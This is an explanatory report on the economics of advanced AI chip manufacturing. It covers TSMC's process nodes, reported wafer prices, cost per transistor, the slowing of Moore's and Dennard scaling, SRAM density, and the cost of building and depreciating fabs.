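# The cost of frontier AI computing and whether smaller chip nodes still pay off

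## What is a chip node, and when does a new one pay off?

A process node is a generation of technology for manufacturing computer chips. Chipmakers introduce a new node every two to three years, each time fitting more transistors, the microscopic switches that do a chip's work, onto the same area of silicon. The number of transistors per unit of area is called the density. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, sells nodes named N5, N3 and N2, for 5, 3 and 2 nanometers, but no part of the transistor is that size any more. A new name doesn't always mean a new generation, either. TSMC describes N4 as an enhanced version of N5, and it counts N4 sales, including Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, as 5-nanometer sales, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. N2, its newest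 node, went into volume production in 2025.

Each node costs more to develop, equip and design for than the one before. For decades few people worried about this, because each new node still made transistors cheaper. That link has weakened just as demand for computing has surged. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that chips and computing time account for 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown. Whether a new node pays off now depends on which costs and benefits are counted, and for which company.

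### From wafer to finished package

A foundry (a company that manufactures other firms' chip designs) supplies a chip designer such as Nvidia with a kit of rules for one node. The designer's engineers then spend a year or longer turning a plan into files that describe the chip's physical layout. Moving to a new node therefore means paying for a new design as well as new silicon.

*How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes the next steps. The foundry turns the files into photomasks, which work like stencils. It coats a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimeters across, with a light-sensitive chemical. It then shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, develops the coating and etches away the material left bare. After hundreds of steps, the wafer carries trillions of transistors, wired together by layers of metal above them. The finest patterns need extreme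 ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Because the foundry processes the wafer as a whole, it spends roughly the same on every wafer of a given node regardless of the chip design, so greater density spreads that cost over more transistors.

The patterned wafer then goes to a packaging plant, which cuts it into rectangular pieces called dies, tests them and encloses the good ones in a protective package. The finished part goes through another test at extreme temperatures and voltages. Yield is the share of dies, or of finished packages, that work.

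An AI chip combines memory dies with a logic die, which does the arithmetic. The logic die sits idle unless data reaches it quickly, so memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) stack memory dies into high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Advanced packaging then joins these stacks to the logic die. TSMC's main version, CoWoS, places six HBM stacks beside the processor in Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2022. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 99 percent chance of going on correctly, only about 89 percent of stacks come out intact, and a failure in the last step can ruin a working logic die. HBM is also the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI. A new logic node does not directly reduce that cost.

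Five kinds of company stand between the silicon and the person who types a question into a chatbot.

| Company | Examples | What it sells | Usual unit of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | TSMC | Processed wafers and packaging | Wafer |
| Memory maker | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HBM | Stack |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, AMD | AI chips | Chip |
| Cloud company | Amazon, CoreWeave | Computing time | GPU-hour, one AI chip for one hour |
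| AI developer | OpenAI, Anthropic | Use of a model | Million tokens (pieces of text) |

Some companies hold several of these positions at once. Google designs its own AI chips, installs them in its own data centers and runs its own models on them, so it avoids paying an outside designer's profit.

### Cost and price

Each seller in the chain charges more than it spends, and its price becomes the next firm's cost. The usual measure of the gap is gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of what the company sold. The foundry TSMC reported a gross margin of 67.7 percent in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia's was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

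These margins compound. At TSMC's 67.7 percent margin, a wafer that costs $100 to make sells for about $310. If Nvidia earned its average margin on that silicon, the same $100 would account for about $1,230 of what Nvidia's customers pay. These estimates are rough because both margins are company-wide averages, and neither firm publishes a margin for a single chip. Still, the markups explain how people can quote very different numbers for "the cost of a chip" and all be right.

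Factories complicate the calculation because chipmakers pay for them years before they produce chips. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as factories, machines and data centers. TSMC plans $60 billion to $64 billion of it for 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Accountants spread that sum over the years the assets are used, and each year's share is called depreciation. A cloud company that buys a $34,000 chip and writes it off evenly over five years records $6,800 of depreciation a year, whether or not it uses the chip.

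The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, modeled the 2020 prices of TSMC's wafers. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* estimates that a 5-nanometer wafer sold for $16,988, of which $4,235 was capital used up in making it and $12,753 was other costs and markup combined. The split looks like a fixed assumption rather than a measurement, since the second figure is almost exactly three times the first at all four nodes in the table.

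### The cost of one transistor

Cost per transistor follows from the steps above:

cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (dies per wafer × yield × transistors per die)

Dies per wafer is roughly the wafer's area divided by the area of one die, a little less in practice because rectangles do not fit neatly along a round edge. Yield depends on the size of the die. A common approximation, from the textbook supplement *Integrated Circuit Cost*, is

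yield = 1 ÷ (1 + defects per area × die area ÷ 2)²

If a wafer has one defect for every ten square centimeters, the yield is about 91 percent for a die of one square centimeter and about 51 percent for a die of eight, which is near the size of a big AI processor. The large die has eight times the area but costs about fourteen times as much, so each of its transistors costs nearly 80 percent more. Designers recover part of the loss by building in spare circuits, so that a die with a small flaw can still be sold. For this reason, two sound estimates of cost per transistor at the same node can differ a good deal. Density estimates can vary too, because logic circuits shrink more from node to node than memory circuits do.

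If yield and die size stay constant, the formula makes cost per transistor depend only on wafer cost and density. If density doubles and wafer cost stays the same, cost per transistor halves. According to Chip History Center's *Moore's Law 101*, Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder for whom Moore's Law is named, told an industry planning meeting that growth would not suffer so long as cost per function dropped at least 30 percent with each doubling. By that standard, wafer cost could rise by up to 40 percent with each doubling of density without hurting growth.

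### What Moore claimed in 1965

Moore's law was originally about cost, though most people know it as a statement about how many transistors fit on a chip. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) begins with a curve of cost per component, counting resistors and diodes as well as transistors. Adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because the same piece of silicon and the same package carry more of them. Past a certain point, yield drops fast enough to push the cost per component back up. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per circuit.

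Moore claimed that this cheapest size had doubled roughly every year and would keep doing so for at least ten more years. He expected about 1,000 components by 1970, each at a tenth of the 1965 cost, and 65,000 by 1975. He based the forecast on a line through only five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

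If a company keeps doubling the transistors on a chip but pays more for each one, the popular version of Moore's law still holds, but Moore's own version does not. Moore also said that a large system might be cheaper to build as several small circuits, packaged separately and wired together. Advanced packaging now does something close to this for AI chips.

### Dennard scaling and its end

Smaller nodes used to make transistors faster and more power-efficient as well as cheaper. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a whole transistor shrinks in proportion; the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) includes their paper in full. If engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by a factor κ, the current also falls by κ, as does the capacitance, the charge the circuit must move for each volt. The circuit then switches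 κ times faster, and its power, which is voltage times current, falls by κ². Its area also falls by κ², so the heat from each square millimeter stays the same.

With a scaling factor κ of about 1.4, each transistor took up half the area. A designer could put twice as many on the same chip and run them 40 percent faster without better cooling. The energy for each switching operation fell by nearly two-thirds. Software ran faster without being rewritten, and processor clock speeds climbed until about the end of 2004.

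The arrangement depended on lowering the voltage with each generation, and that became impossible. A transistor needs a certain voltage to switch cleanly between on and off, and below it current leaks through even when the switch is off. According to the chip-technology company Rambus, once threshold and operating voltages stop falling, engineers can no longer both hold power constant from one generation to the next and get the full gain in speed. Switching power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency. With voltage fixed, the same halving of area means each square millimeter gives off 1.4 times as much heat at an unchanged clock speed, and twice as much if the clock speeds up by the old 40 percent. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds much, spread the work over many parallel circuits and left parts of some chips switched off.

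The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that decades of rising transistor counts could not have happened without this effect, because the chips would have melted. That seems right for the decades before 2005. Since then, density has kept rising without it, helped by new materials and transistor shapes that save some power in other ways. The savings are smaller now. According to the trade report *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, N2 uses 25 to 30 percent less power than N3E, an improved version of N3, at the same speed, or runs 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power. Density rises by only 15 percent for a chip with a typical mix of circuits.

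### Three tests of a new node

"Does a new node pay?" can mean at least three things, and they can have different answers.

The transistor test, which comes from Moore, is whether a node lowers the cost per transistor. N2 fits 15 percent more transistors in the same area, so at equal yield it fails this test if a wafer costs over 15 percent more to make. The rumored prices in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* put the rise from N3 at 50 percent or more. These figures are unconfirmed and are prices rather than costs, but the increase is far above 15 percent.

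By the computation test, a new node pays off if it makes a given amount of AI arithmetic cheaper, counting memory, packaging, buildings and electricity as well as logic silicon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buying and running an AI chip over its life costs $100, of which the logic dies account for $10. A new node makes those dies cost 50 percent more, which raises the total to $105, and the chip runs 15 percent faster at the same power. Each computation then costs about 9 percent less, although each transistor costs more. If logic made up more than 30 percent of the original total, each computation would cost more. The saving also shrinks if the memory cannot supply data fast enough for the faster chip.

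Lower power use strengthens the case for a new node when a site's electricity supply is fixed. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer as of March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If its logic dies drew all of that power, cutting their use by 25 to 30 percent would leave room for 33 to 43 percent more computing on the same connection. Memory, networking and cooling also draw power, so the real gain is smaller. In CSET's 2020 model, a large chip cost its designer $233 at 7 nanometers and $238 at 5, because the 5-nanometer wafer was more expensive but yielded about 71 chips instead of 40. Transistors had stopped getting cheaper, but the newer chip used 30 percent less power for the same work. CSET's *AI Chips* estimated that using older AI chips costs at least ten times as much as using the newest. That figure includes gains from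 better chip design, so it overstates the benefit of the node alone.

The same caution applies to the H100. It cost six times as much as Nvidia's 2016 P100 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI does not specify a number format for this count, and part of the improvement came from chips that calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. Buyers benefit either way, but the newer node does not account for all of the improvement.

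A node passes the return test if the companies that funded it get back more than they spent, after allowing for what the money could have earned elsewhere. Gross margin is only a partial measure because it leaves out research and factories still under construction. TSMC expected the rapid build-up of N2 to lower its margin by 3 to 4 percentage points at first. The margin fell in the third quarter of 2026, but net profit reached a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). For TSMC, at least, a node that makes transistors more expensive has so far been good business.

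Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, attributes this to a change in what buyers measure. AI companies judge a chip by its throughput per watt and by the revenue a cluster of the chips can bring in, and they will pay a premium for silicon that does well on both. Bajarin, a chip industry analyst, thinks that without AI, rising transistor costs would have limited further nodes much more. That seems plausible, and it makes the return test depend on demand far more than the other two tests do. TSMC collects its money when it delivers a wafer. The cloud company that bought the finished chip has to rent it out for years before it knows whether the purchase paid off, so a fall in what AI developers can charge would hurt the cloud company first.

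## Are transistors still getting cheaper?

Transistors are probably no longer getting cheaper for a company that buys its wafers from TSMC. Published estimates mostly agree that cost per transistor stopped falling at its old pace around the 28-nanometer node, which TSMC put into mass production in about 2012. Since N5, some analysts find the cost roughly flat, while one estimates that it doubles by A16, the node after N2. TSMC publishes density gains but not prices, and the estimates differ mostly because analysts assume different wafer prices and consider different kinds of chip.

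### The stall at 28 nanometers

In March 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, chief executive of MonolithIC 3D, which works on stacking circuits in layers, called 28 nanometers the last node of Moore's law. He argued that chipmakers could keep making transistors smaller, but not cheaper (Design & Reuse, *28 nm*, 2014). He used Moore's own measure, the minimum cost per component, and expected it to stay lowest at 28 nanometers for many years.

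Or-Bach (2014) noted that lithography, the printing of patterns with light, was costing more and more per wafer, and that extreme ultraviolet machines were not ready to simplify it. Because the 28-nanometer process was already mature, Or-Bach did not expect better yield to double the most economical chip size again. Foundries' disclosures about the 20- and 16-nanometer nodes suggested little saving per transistor. Or-Bach expected most complete chips to cost more at these nodes than at 28 nanometers, because their memory and input/output circuits would barely shrink.

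This was a forecast from someone whose company stood to gain if shrinking transistors stopped making them cheaper. Intel forecast the opposite. At a design conference in 2015, Intel fellow Vivek Singh showed a chart on which cost per transistor fell in a straight line and then fell faster at 14 and 10 nanometers, according to *Intel -- The Litmus Test* (Or-Bach, 2015). Both forecasts could in principle have come true, because Intel made its own chips and paid no foundry markup. But Intel had not yet brought its 10-nanometer chips to market, and it ran into trouble around 2017 (LaPedus, 2025, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*).

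Better evidence came in December 2023, when Milind Shah of Google taught a short course at IEDM, the industry's main research conference on transistors. Each new node used to cut the cost of a transistor by about 30 percent, the drop that Moore thought growth required. Or-Bach reported in Semiconductor Digest that Shah found these cuts had stopped at 28 nanometers and the cost had stayed flat since. *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, in Tom's Hardware, describes Shah's chart, which sets the cost of 100 million transistors at 28 nanometers to 1 and shows it flat or higher at later nodes. Google buys chips and has no obvious stake in declaring Moore's law dead, so the finding carries more weight than Or-Bach's forecast did. But neither account gives the wafer prices and yields behind the chart, so the cost could easily have risen or fallen by a few percent where it is described as flat.

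Wafer prices explain most of the stall. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* collects reported prices over two decades. A 90-nanometer wafer cost $2,000 in 2004 and a 28-nanometer wafer cost $3,000 in 2014, an increase of only 50% over several generations. The price then rose to $6,000 for 10 nanometers in 2016, $10,000 for 7 nanometers in 2018 and $16,000 for N5 in 2020. Wafer prices rose more than fivefold between 28 nanometers and N5, so density had to rise as much to keep the cost per transistor from increasing, which it roughly did if Shah is right.

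### N3 and the typical chip

In *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, Patel and Ahmad (2022), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compared N5 with N3E, the version of N3 that they expected most designers to choose. They estimated that an N3E wafer would cost about 35 percent more than an N5 wafer. The estimate came from industry rumor, but it was consistent with TSMC's announced budgets for its Arizona factories, which implied 38 to 55 percent more spending for each wafer of monthly capacity.

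At its densest, N3E fits about 56 percent more transistors into the same area. If a wafer costs 1.35 times as much and holds 1.56 times as many transistors, each transistor costs about 13 percent less. Patel and Ahmad round the saving to 15 percent and call it the smallest for any major node in more than 50 years.

Even that was a best case, because the 56 percent applies to the most compact of TSMC's transistor layouts on a single processor core, the Arm Cortex-A72. With the other layouts, which give faster transistors, Patel and Ahmad found the cost per transistor flat or higher. For a whole chip, which TSMC assumes is 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 20 percent analog circuits, it gave a density gain of only 1.3 times. Dividing 1.35 by 1.3 puts the cost per transistor about 4 percent above that of N5, which Patel and Ahmad reasonably call flat.

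TSMC announced that N5 would pack logic 1.84 times as densely as N7. The real gain was closer to 1.52 times, according to Patel and Ahmad, who accuse the company of lying.

### Why whole chips shrink so little

Logic shrinks more than the rest of the die, so a whole chip gains less density than the headline figure for logic. In TSMC's standard mix, logic takes up half the die. If the logic doubles in density and the other circuits stay the same size, the chip shrinks to 75 percent of its former area, which raises its overall density by a third. Shrinking the logic further could not bring the chip below half its old size.

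Input and output circuits shrink little because they must handle the voltages and currents needed to connect to other chips. The shrinking of on-chip memory, called SRAM, stalled more recently. SRAM stores each bit in six transistors, right beside the circuits that need it. TSMC's smallest N5 memory cell covers 0.021 square micrometers. WikiChip's *IEDM 2022* reported that the original N3 cell was 5 percent smaller, at 0.0199, but that N3E returned to 0.021. Patel and Ahmad say TSMC went back to the larger cell because of yield.

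The standard SRAM cell is the same size on N2 as it was on N5 five years earlier. TSMC's *Memory*, which summarizes a paper the company presented in 2025, gives the N2 cell as 0.021 square micrometers. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* had given about 0.0175, which suggested that the cells were shrinking again.

TSMC still fitted about 10 percent more memory into each square millimeter of N2 by trimming the circuitry around the memory cells. As LaPedus explains, the cells in a column share a wire called a bitline, which the chip uses to read them. Idle cells leak a little current onto the bitline, and if there are too many, the chip can't detect the signal from the cell it is reading. N2's transistors have a better ratio of on-current to leakage, so TSMC could raise the limit from 256 cells per bitline to 512, and the reading circuits take up less of the block.

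Even if TSMC could remove all the remaining overhead from its N2 memory blocks, density would rise by only another quarter. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, calculates that cells filled about two thirds of a memory block at 7 nanometers. The same calculation for N2, using 38.1 million bits per square millimeter at 0.021 square micrometers each, gives 80 percent.

Designers can avoid part of the problem by splitting a chip into several dies. Patel and Ahmad predicted that N3 would lead many companies to make only the computing logic on the newest node, leave memory and analog circuits on older, cheaper nodes, and join the pieces with advanced packaging. Smaller dies also have higher yields, but the packaging adds cost, and Tom's Hardware notes that chips made of several dies tend to use more power.

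### What a wafer costs

Wafer prices are not public. TSMC negotiates with each customer separately, and in July 2026 it responded to reports of a coming increase by saying that it does not comment on pricing, according to *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026). The available figures come from analysts, the trade press and unnamed suppliers.

| Node | Reported price of a wafer | Density gain for a typical chip |
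|---|---|---|
| N5 | $16,000 | |
| N3 | $18,000 to $27,000 | 1.3 times N5 (for N3E) |
| N2 | about $30,000 | 1.15 times N3E |
| A16 | up to $45,000 | 1.07 to 1.10 times N2P, an improved N2 |

Reports disagree about how much more N2 wafers cost than N3 wafers because they give different prices for N3. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) covers two reports from the same month that both put an N2 wafer at about $30,000. EE Times priced an N3 wafer at around $20,000, which makes N2 over 50 percent more expensive. Suppliers quoted by Investor.com priced N3 at $25,000 to $27,000 and put N2 only 10 to 20 percent higher. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, gives a gap of 66 percent, which matches a $30,000 N2 wafer if N3 costs $18,000.

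Jones has the most careful evidence on N3. Jones's firm, TechInsights, sells models of chip costs, and before N3 entered production some of its customers insisted that a wafer would cost $20,000 to $25,000. Once production began, TechInsights worked backward from TSMC's financial statements and concluded that large buyers were paying thousands of dollars less than $20,000. Jones's explanation was that published prices tend to reflect small orders, and TSMC charges much less for large ones. For the same reason, Jones expected an N2 wafer to cost less than $30,000. Jones gave these estimates in February 2025, and TSMC has raised N3 prices since.

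N2's density gain is easier to pin down. TSMC's *Logic* puts it at more than 1.15 times the previous 3-nanometer node, which Jones takes to mean N3E. That is already the gain for a typical mix of circuits, so nobody should mark it down a second time for memory, as they should with N3's 56 percent. Logic alone gains up to 20 percent, according to *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. At equal yield, each transistor's cost changes as follows from N3E to N2:

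| N2 wafer price compared with N3 | Typical chip (1.15 times the density) | Logic only (1.20 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 4% cheaper | 8% cheaper |
| 20% higher | 4% more expensive | no change |
| 50% higher | 30% more expensive | 25% more expensive |
| 66% higher | 44% more expensive | 38% more expensive |

Even in the most favorable of these cases, a designer who moves only logic to N2 saves 8 percent before paying for the extra packaging, well short of the old 30 percent saving.

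Assuming equal yield also understates N2's current cost per transistor. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) cites investors who consider N3 cheaper and more dependable for AI chips while N2's yield is still improving. If 10 percent fewer N2 dies worked, each working transistor would cost 11 percent more.

The reported numbers are worse for A16, which brings power in through the back of the wafer. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) gives it up to 10 percent more density than N2P on an Arm processor core. At $45,000, an A16 wafer would cost 50 percent more than an N2 wafer, so each transistor would cost 36 to 40 percent more. A buyer would need another reason to choose A16, such as lower power use.

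Prices moved again in 2026 because AI companies wanted more wafers than TSMC could make. In the middle of the year, TSMC raised prices by up to 15 percent on the N3 versions in shortest supply, according to 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*. That makes N2 a better deal relative to N3, but it doesn't make any transistor cheaper. If an N3 wafer goes from $20,000 to $23,000 and an N2 wafer stays at $30,000, the premium per transistor at N2 drops from 30 percent to 13 percent.

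Further price increases will probably reach every node, so a designer could pay more per transistor without changing nodes. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reported that TSMC planned to raise prices on advanced nodes by a baseline 5 to 10 percent in 2027, and by another 10 to 15 percent for customers who want additional capacity for AI and other high-performance chips. By November, chip designers were hearing that they should expect wafer prices to rise by 10 to more than 20 percent in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). 董 reports that even the price of the 28-nanometer node, where Or-Bach saw the lowest cost per transistor, may rise by as much as 10 percent after three years without a change.

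### Has the curve turned upward?

Bajarin thinks transistors are now getting more expensive, and calls the change an inversion. In Bajarin's April 2026 model, the cost of a billion transistors on a large, single-die AI chip rises from about $5.4 at N5 to about $11 at A16, though the A16 figure could plausibly be anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens. Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than about how high it is. The model uses wafer price as an input, so its estimates reflect what a chip designer pays and not just what TSMC spends. The full model is available only to paying subscribers.

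Reported wafer prices allow a rough check of Bajarin's range. From N5 to A16, the wafer price rises 2.8 times, from $16,000 to $45,000, while density rises about 1.6 times (1.3 × 1.15 × 1.07 to 1.10). At equal yield, the $5.4 at N5 becomes roughly $9.4 at A16, which is within the range. Reaching $11 would require a yield about 15 percent lower at A16, which is plausible for a very large die on a new process. But the $45,000 price comes from Taiwanese press reports of what TSMC was considering. At $36,000, which is 20 percent above the N2 price, the same calculation gives $7.5.

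N2 is a better test, because nearly every report puts its wafer price close to $30,000. That is 1.9 times the $16,000 price of an N5 wafer for about 1.5 times the density, so each transistor costs about 25 percent more. The disputed price of N3 affects only when that increase happened. If N3 wafers cost $20,000, transistors became 4 percent cheaper at N3 and then 30 percent more expensive at N2. If they cost $26,000, the whole 25 percent increase came at N3, and N2 added almost nothing. Reports that N2 wafers cost only 10 to 20 percent more than N3 wafers therefore mostly imply that the increase came at N3.

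The weak point in this comparison is the $16,000 price for an N5 wafer, which dates from 2020. If an N5 wafer now costs about $20,000, a transistor costs the same on N2 as on N5. The 2027 price increases could bring N5 closer to that level. A comparison at today's prices might therefore show a much smaller rise in cost per transistor from N5 to N2, although an N2 transistor would still cost more than an N5 transistor did in 2020.

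Price is also a poor guide to manufacturing cost when the foundry's margin is changing. Suppose a foundry sells one node's wafers for $20,000 at a 55 percent margin and the next node's for $30,000 at 65 percent. The price rises by 50 percent, but the cost of making a wafer rises by only 17 percent, from $9,000 to $10,500. With 15 percent more density, a transistor costs 30 percent more to buy and about 1 percent more to make. TSMC's overall margin had been rising, but the N2 ramp-up is holding it down for now, so the cost of making early N2 wafers may have risen by at least as much as their price.

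Bajarin's own factory cost figures imply a smaller increase than the headline number. Bajarin puts the cost of building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at about $16 billion for N5 and $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16. Because A16 fits more transistors on a wafer, its capital cost per transistor is 6 to 17 percent higher than N5's at equal yield. Capital is only part of a wafer's cost, but a doubling would require a large loss of yield, much higher running costs or a bigger markup.

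Comparing one new node with the next also leaves out cost reductions within a node after its launch. TSMC makes N4 with fewer masks and at a lower cost per wafer than N5, and N4 circuits take up 6 percent less area, according to Patel and Ahmad. Transistors in the N5 family therefore got cheaper to make after launch, although TSMC may not have passed on the whole saving. N2 transistors will probably also get cheaper to make as yield rises.

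Chip designers very likely pay more for a transistor on N2 than they paid for one on N5 in 2020, and the increase is probably closer to 25% than to 100%. It remains unproven whether an N2 transistor will also cost TSMC more to make once the node matures.

A14, which TSMC plans to produce in volume in 2028, has a better chance of keeping the cost per transistor from rising. TSMC told investors in July 2026 that A14 would give close to 20 percent more chip density than N2. A follow-up called A13, due in 2029, shrinks A14's layout by 3 percent in each direction, saving about 6 percent of the area. If N2 wafers still sell for $30,000, an A14 wafer can cost up to about $36,000 before its transistors become more expensive than N2's. Sims reports that an A14 wafer could cost up to $45,000, which would make its transistors 25 percent more expensive than N2's.

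## What do the factories cost, and do chipmakers earn it back?

TSMC earns back much more than it spends on factories. Samsung and Intel, the only other companies still manufacturing at the leading edge, are losing money on their foundries. All three buy much the same machines, so the difference in profit comes mostly from how many good wafers each can sell. Factories keep getting more expensive, but more slowly than the industry's old rule of thumb implies.

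### Rock's law and recent factories

Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory, or fab, doubles about every four years. Some people credit it to the investor Arthur Rock, and others to Gordon Moore, calling it Moore's second law. It describes the rising cost of keeping up with his first law. If factory costs grew faster than chip sales for long enough, nobody could pay for the next fab.

The cost of a new fab has recently grown more slowly than doubling every four years. In 2015 Samsung was planning a plant that would cost about $14 billion, and doubling that every four years gives about $94 billion for a new fab in 2026. *The end of automatic cost decline*, an essay by the pricing consultancy Simon-Kucher, puts an advanced fab at $15 billion to $20 billion. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, which its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said was enough for "probably"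 four or more plants. If so, they would cost an average of at most $25 billion each, and some of them will do packaging.

Plants differ in size, so the cost of a fixed amount of capacity is a better check. Bajarin puts the cost of capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at $16 billion for N5 and $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16. That is an increase of 75 to 88 percent in the roughly five years between N5 and N2, or a doubling about every six years. Under Rock's law, the same capacity would have cost about $38 billion by N2.

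TSMC has confirmed that the cost of building capacity is rising, but not by how much. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors that the cost of building a given amount of capacity is "substantially higher" for N2 than for N3, and will be higher still for A14.

Factory cost per transistor matters more to Moore's law than the total cost of a factory. It used to fall steeply because transistor density grew faster than the cost of a production line. By Bajarin's numbers, factory cost per transistor rose 17 to 25 percent from N5 to N2.

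### Why each production line costs more

Lithography machines are the most visible reason. ASML's standard extreme ultraviolet machine starts at about $220 million, according to Simon-Kucher, and its High-NA successor costs around $380 million. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and a wider cone prints finer lines. A further generation, Hyper-NA, could cost more than $700 million in the early 2030s.

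Besides costing more, the High-NA machine covers only half the usual area with each exposure. It costs 1.7 times as much and needs twice as many exposures per wafer, so if each exposure took the same time, the machine time for a wafer would cost about 3.5 times as much. The actual gap is smaller because ASML designed the newer machine to move wafers faster. Still, a chipmaker saves money only if one High-NA pass replaces several ordinary ones. The smaller field is a particular problem for AI chips, whose largest dies fill most of an ordinary exposure. A chipmaker would have to print such a die in two halves and stitch them together.

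Wei told analysts in October that TSMC would wait until 2030 to adopt High-NA, when the technology should be mature and cheap enough for volume production, according to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). He said the company would move to 12-inch photomasks in 2031, which should help with the half-size field. When an analyst suggested that TSMC was falling behind competitors that were adopting the machines sooner, Wei denied that this put it at a disadvantage, but whether he is right will depend on sales and yields over the next few years.

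New transistor designs add process steps, which require more machines. In N3 transistors, the gate that switches the current wraps around three sides of a silicon fin. In N2 transistors, the gate completely surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets, so TSMC must build up alternating layers and then etch some away without damaging the rest. A16's backside power wiring adds more steps. Simon-Kucher expects better etching to eliminate some of the resulting yield loss, but better machines will not eliminate the part caused by how electrons behave around insulating layers only a few atoms thick.

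The same changes make old machines less useful. A foundry that moves to a new node can normally reuse some of the tools from its previous line. Bajarin puts the reuse rate at 60 to 70 percent for the last major transition and says it is collapsing at N2 and A16. Suppose a new line needs $20 billion worth of tools. If the foundry can reuse 65 percent of them, it spends $7 billion on new ones. If it can reuse only 30 percent (an invented figure), it spends $14 billion.

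Reusing equipment also has a cost, because the old line stops producing. TSMC is converting some N5 tools to N3 because N3 capacity is scarcer, even though N5 still brought in 28 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The two nodes share much of their equipment. TSMC normally stops expanding a node once it reaches its target capacity, but in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) Wei announced new N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, more than three years after N3 entered production.

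Prices for the same tools have also risen. When TSMC raised its 2026 budget in July, Wei named rising demand as the main reason and inflation in tool prices as the second. Fabs outside Taiwan also cost more to run, and TSMC expects them to reduce its gross margin by close to 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in the next several years, as more of its American plants start up.

### Depreciation per wafer

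Spreading Bajarin's estimates over five years of output gives a cost per wafer. A line that makes 50,000 wafers a month makes 3 million in that time. Five years is a fair life for the machines. A Bank of America analyst pointed out on TSMC's April call that some N3 equipment, in use since late 2022, would finish depreciating by 2027. Buildings last longer, so the figures below are a little high.

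| Share of capacity in use | N5 line ($16 billion) | N2 or A16 line ($28–30 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5,300 | $9,300–$10,000 |
| 75% | $7,100 | $12,400–$13,300 |
| 50% | $10,700 | $18,700–$20,000 |
| 25% | $21,300 | $37,300–$40,000 |

At full capacity, depreciation per wafer is about a third of the reported wafer price at both nodes: $5,300 out of $16,000 for N5, and $9,300 to $10,000 out of about $30,000 for N2. Wafer prices have risen roughly in line with factory costs, which is evidence against TSMC's higher prices being simply a bigger markup, at least for a line that has been running at full capacity for a while.

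Depreciation also leaves out the return investors could have earned elsewhere. If that return is 10 percent a year, an N2 line must bring in about $12,300 to $13,200 per wafer over five years to repay them, roughly a third more than depreciation alone.

Running a factory half-empty hurts margins far more than a high construction cost does. For example, an N2 line that cost $29 billion, sells wafers at $30,000 each, and spends $4,000 per wafer on materials, labor and power (a made-up figure) has a gross margin of 54 percent at full capacity. The margin drops to 22 percent at half capacity, and below about 37 percent the line loses money on every wafer. The real drop would be steeper, because a fab has to pay most of its staff whether or not it has orders.

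Once TSMC has written off the machines, the same line would make an 87 percent margin. Huang told analysts in April that margins on fully depreciated nodes are "generally very high". A node's profit therefore comes late, so a foundry needs customers to keep ordering old nodes for years. A competitor that fills its lines slowly may never get to that stage.

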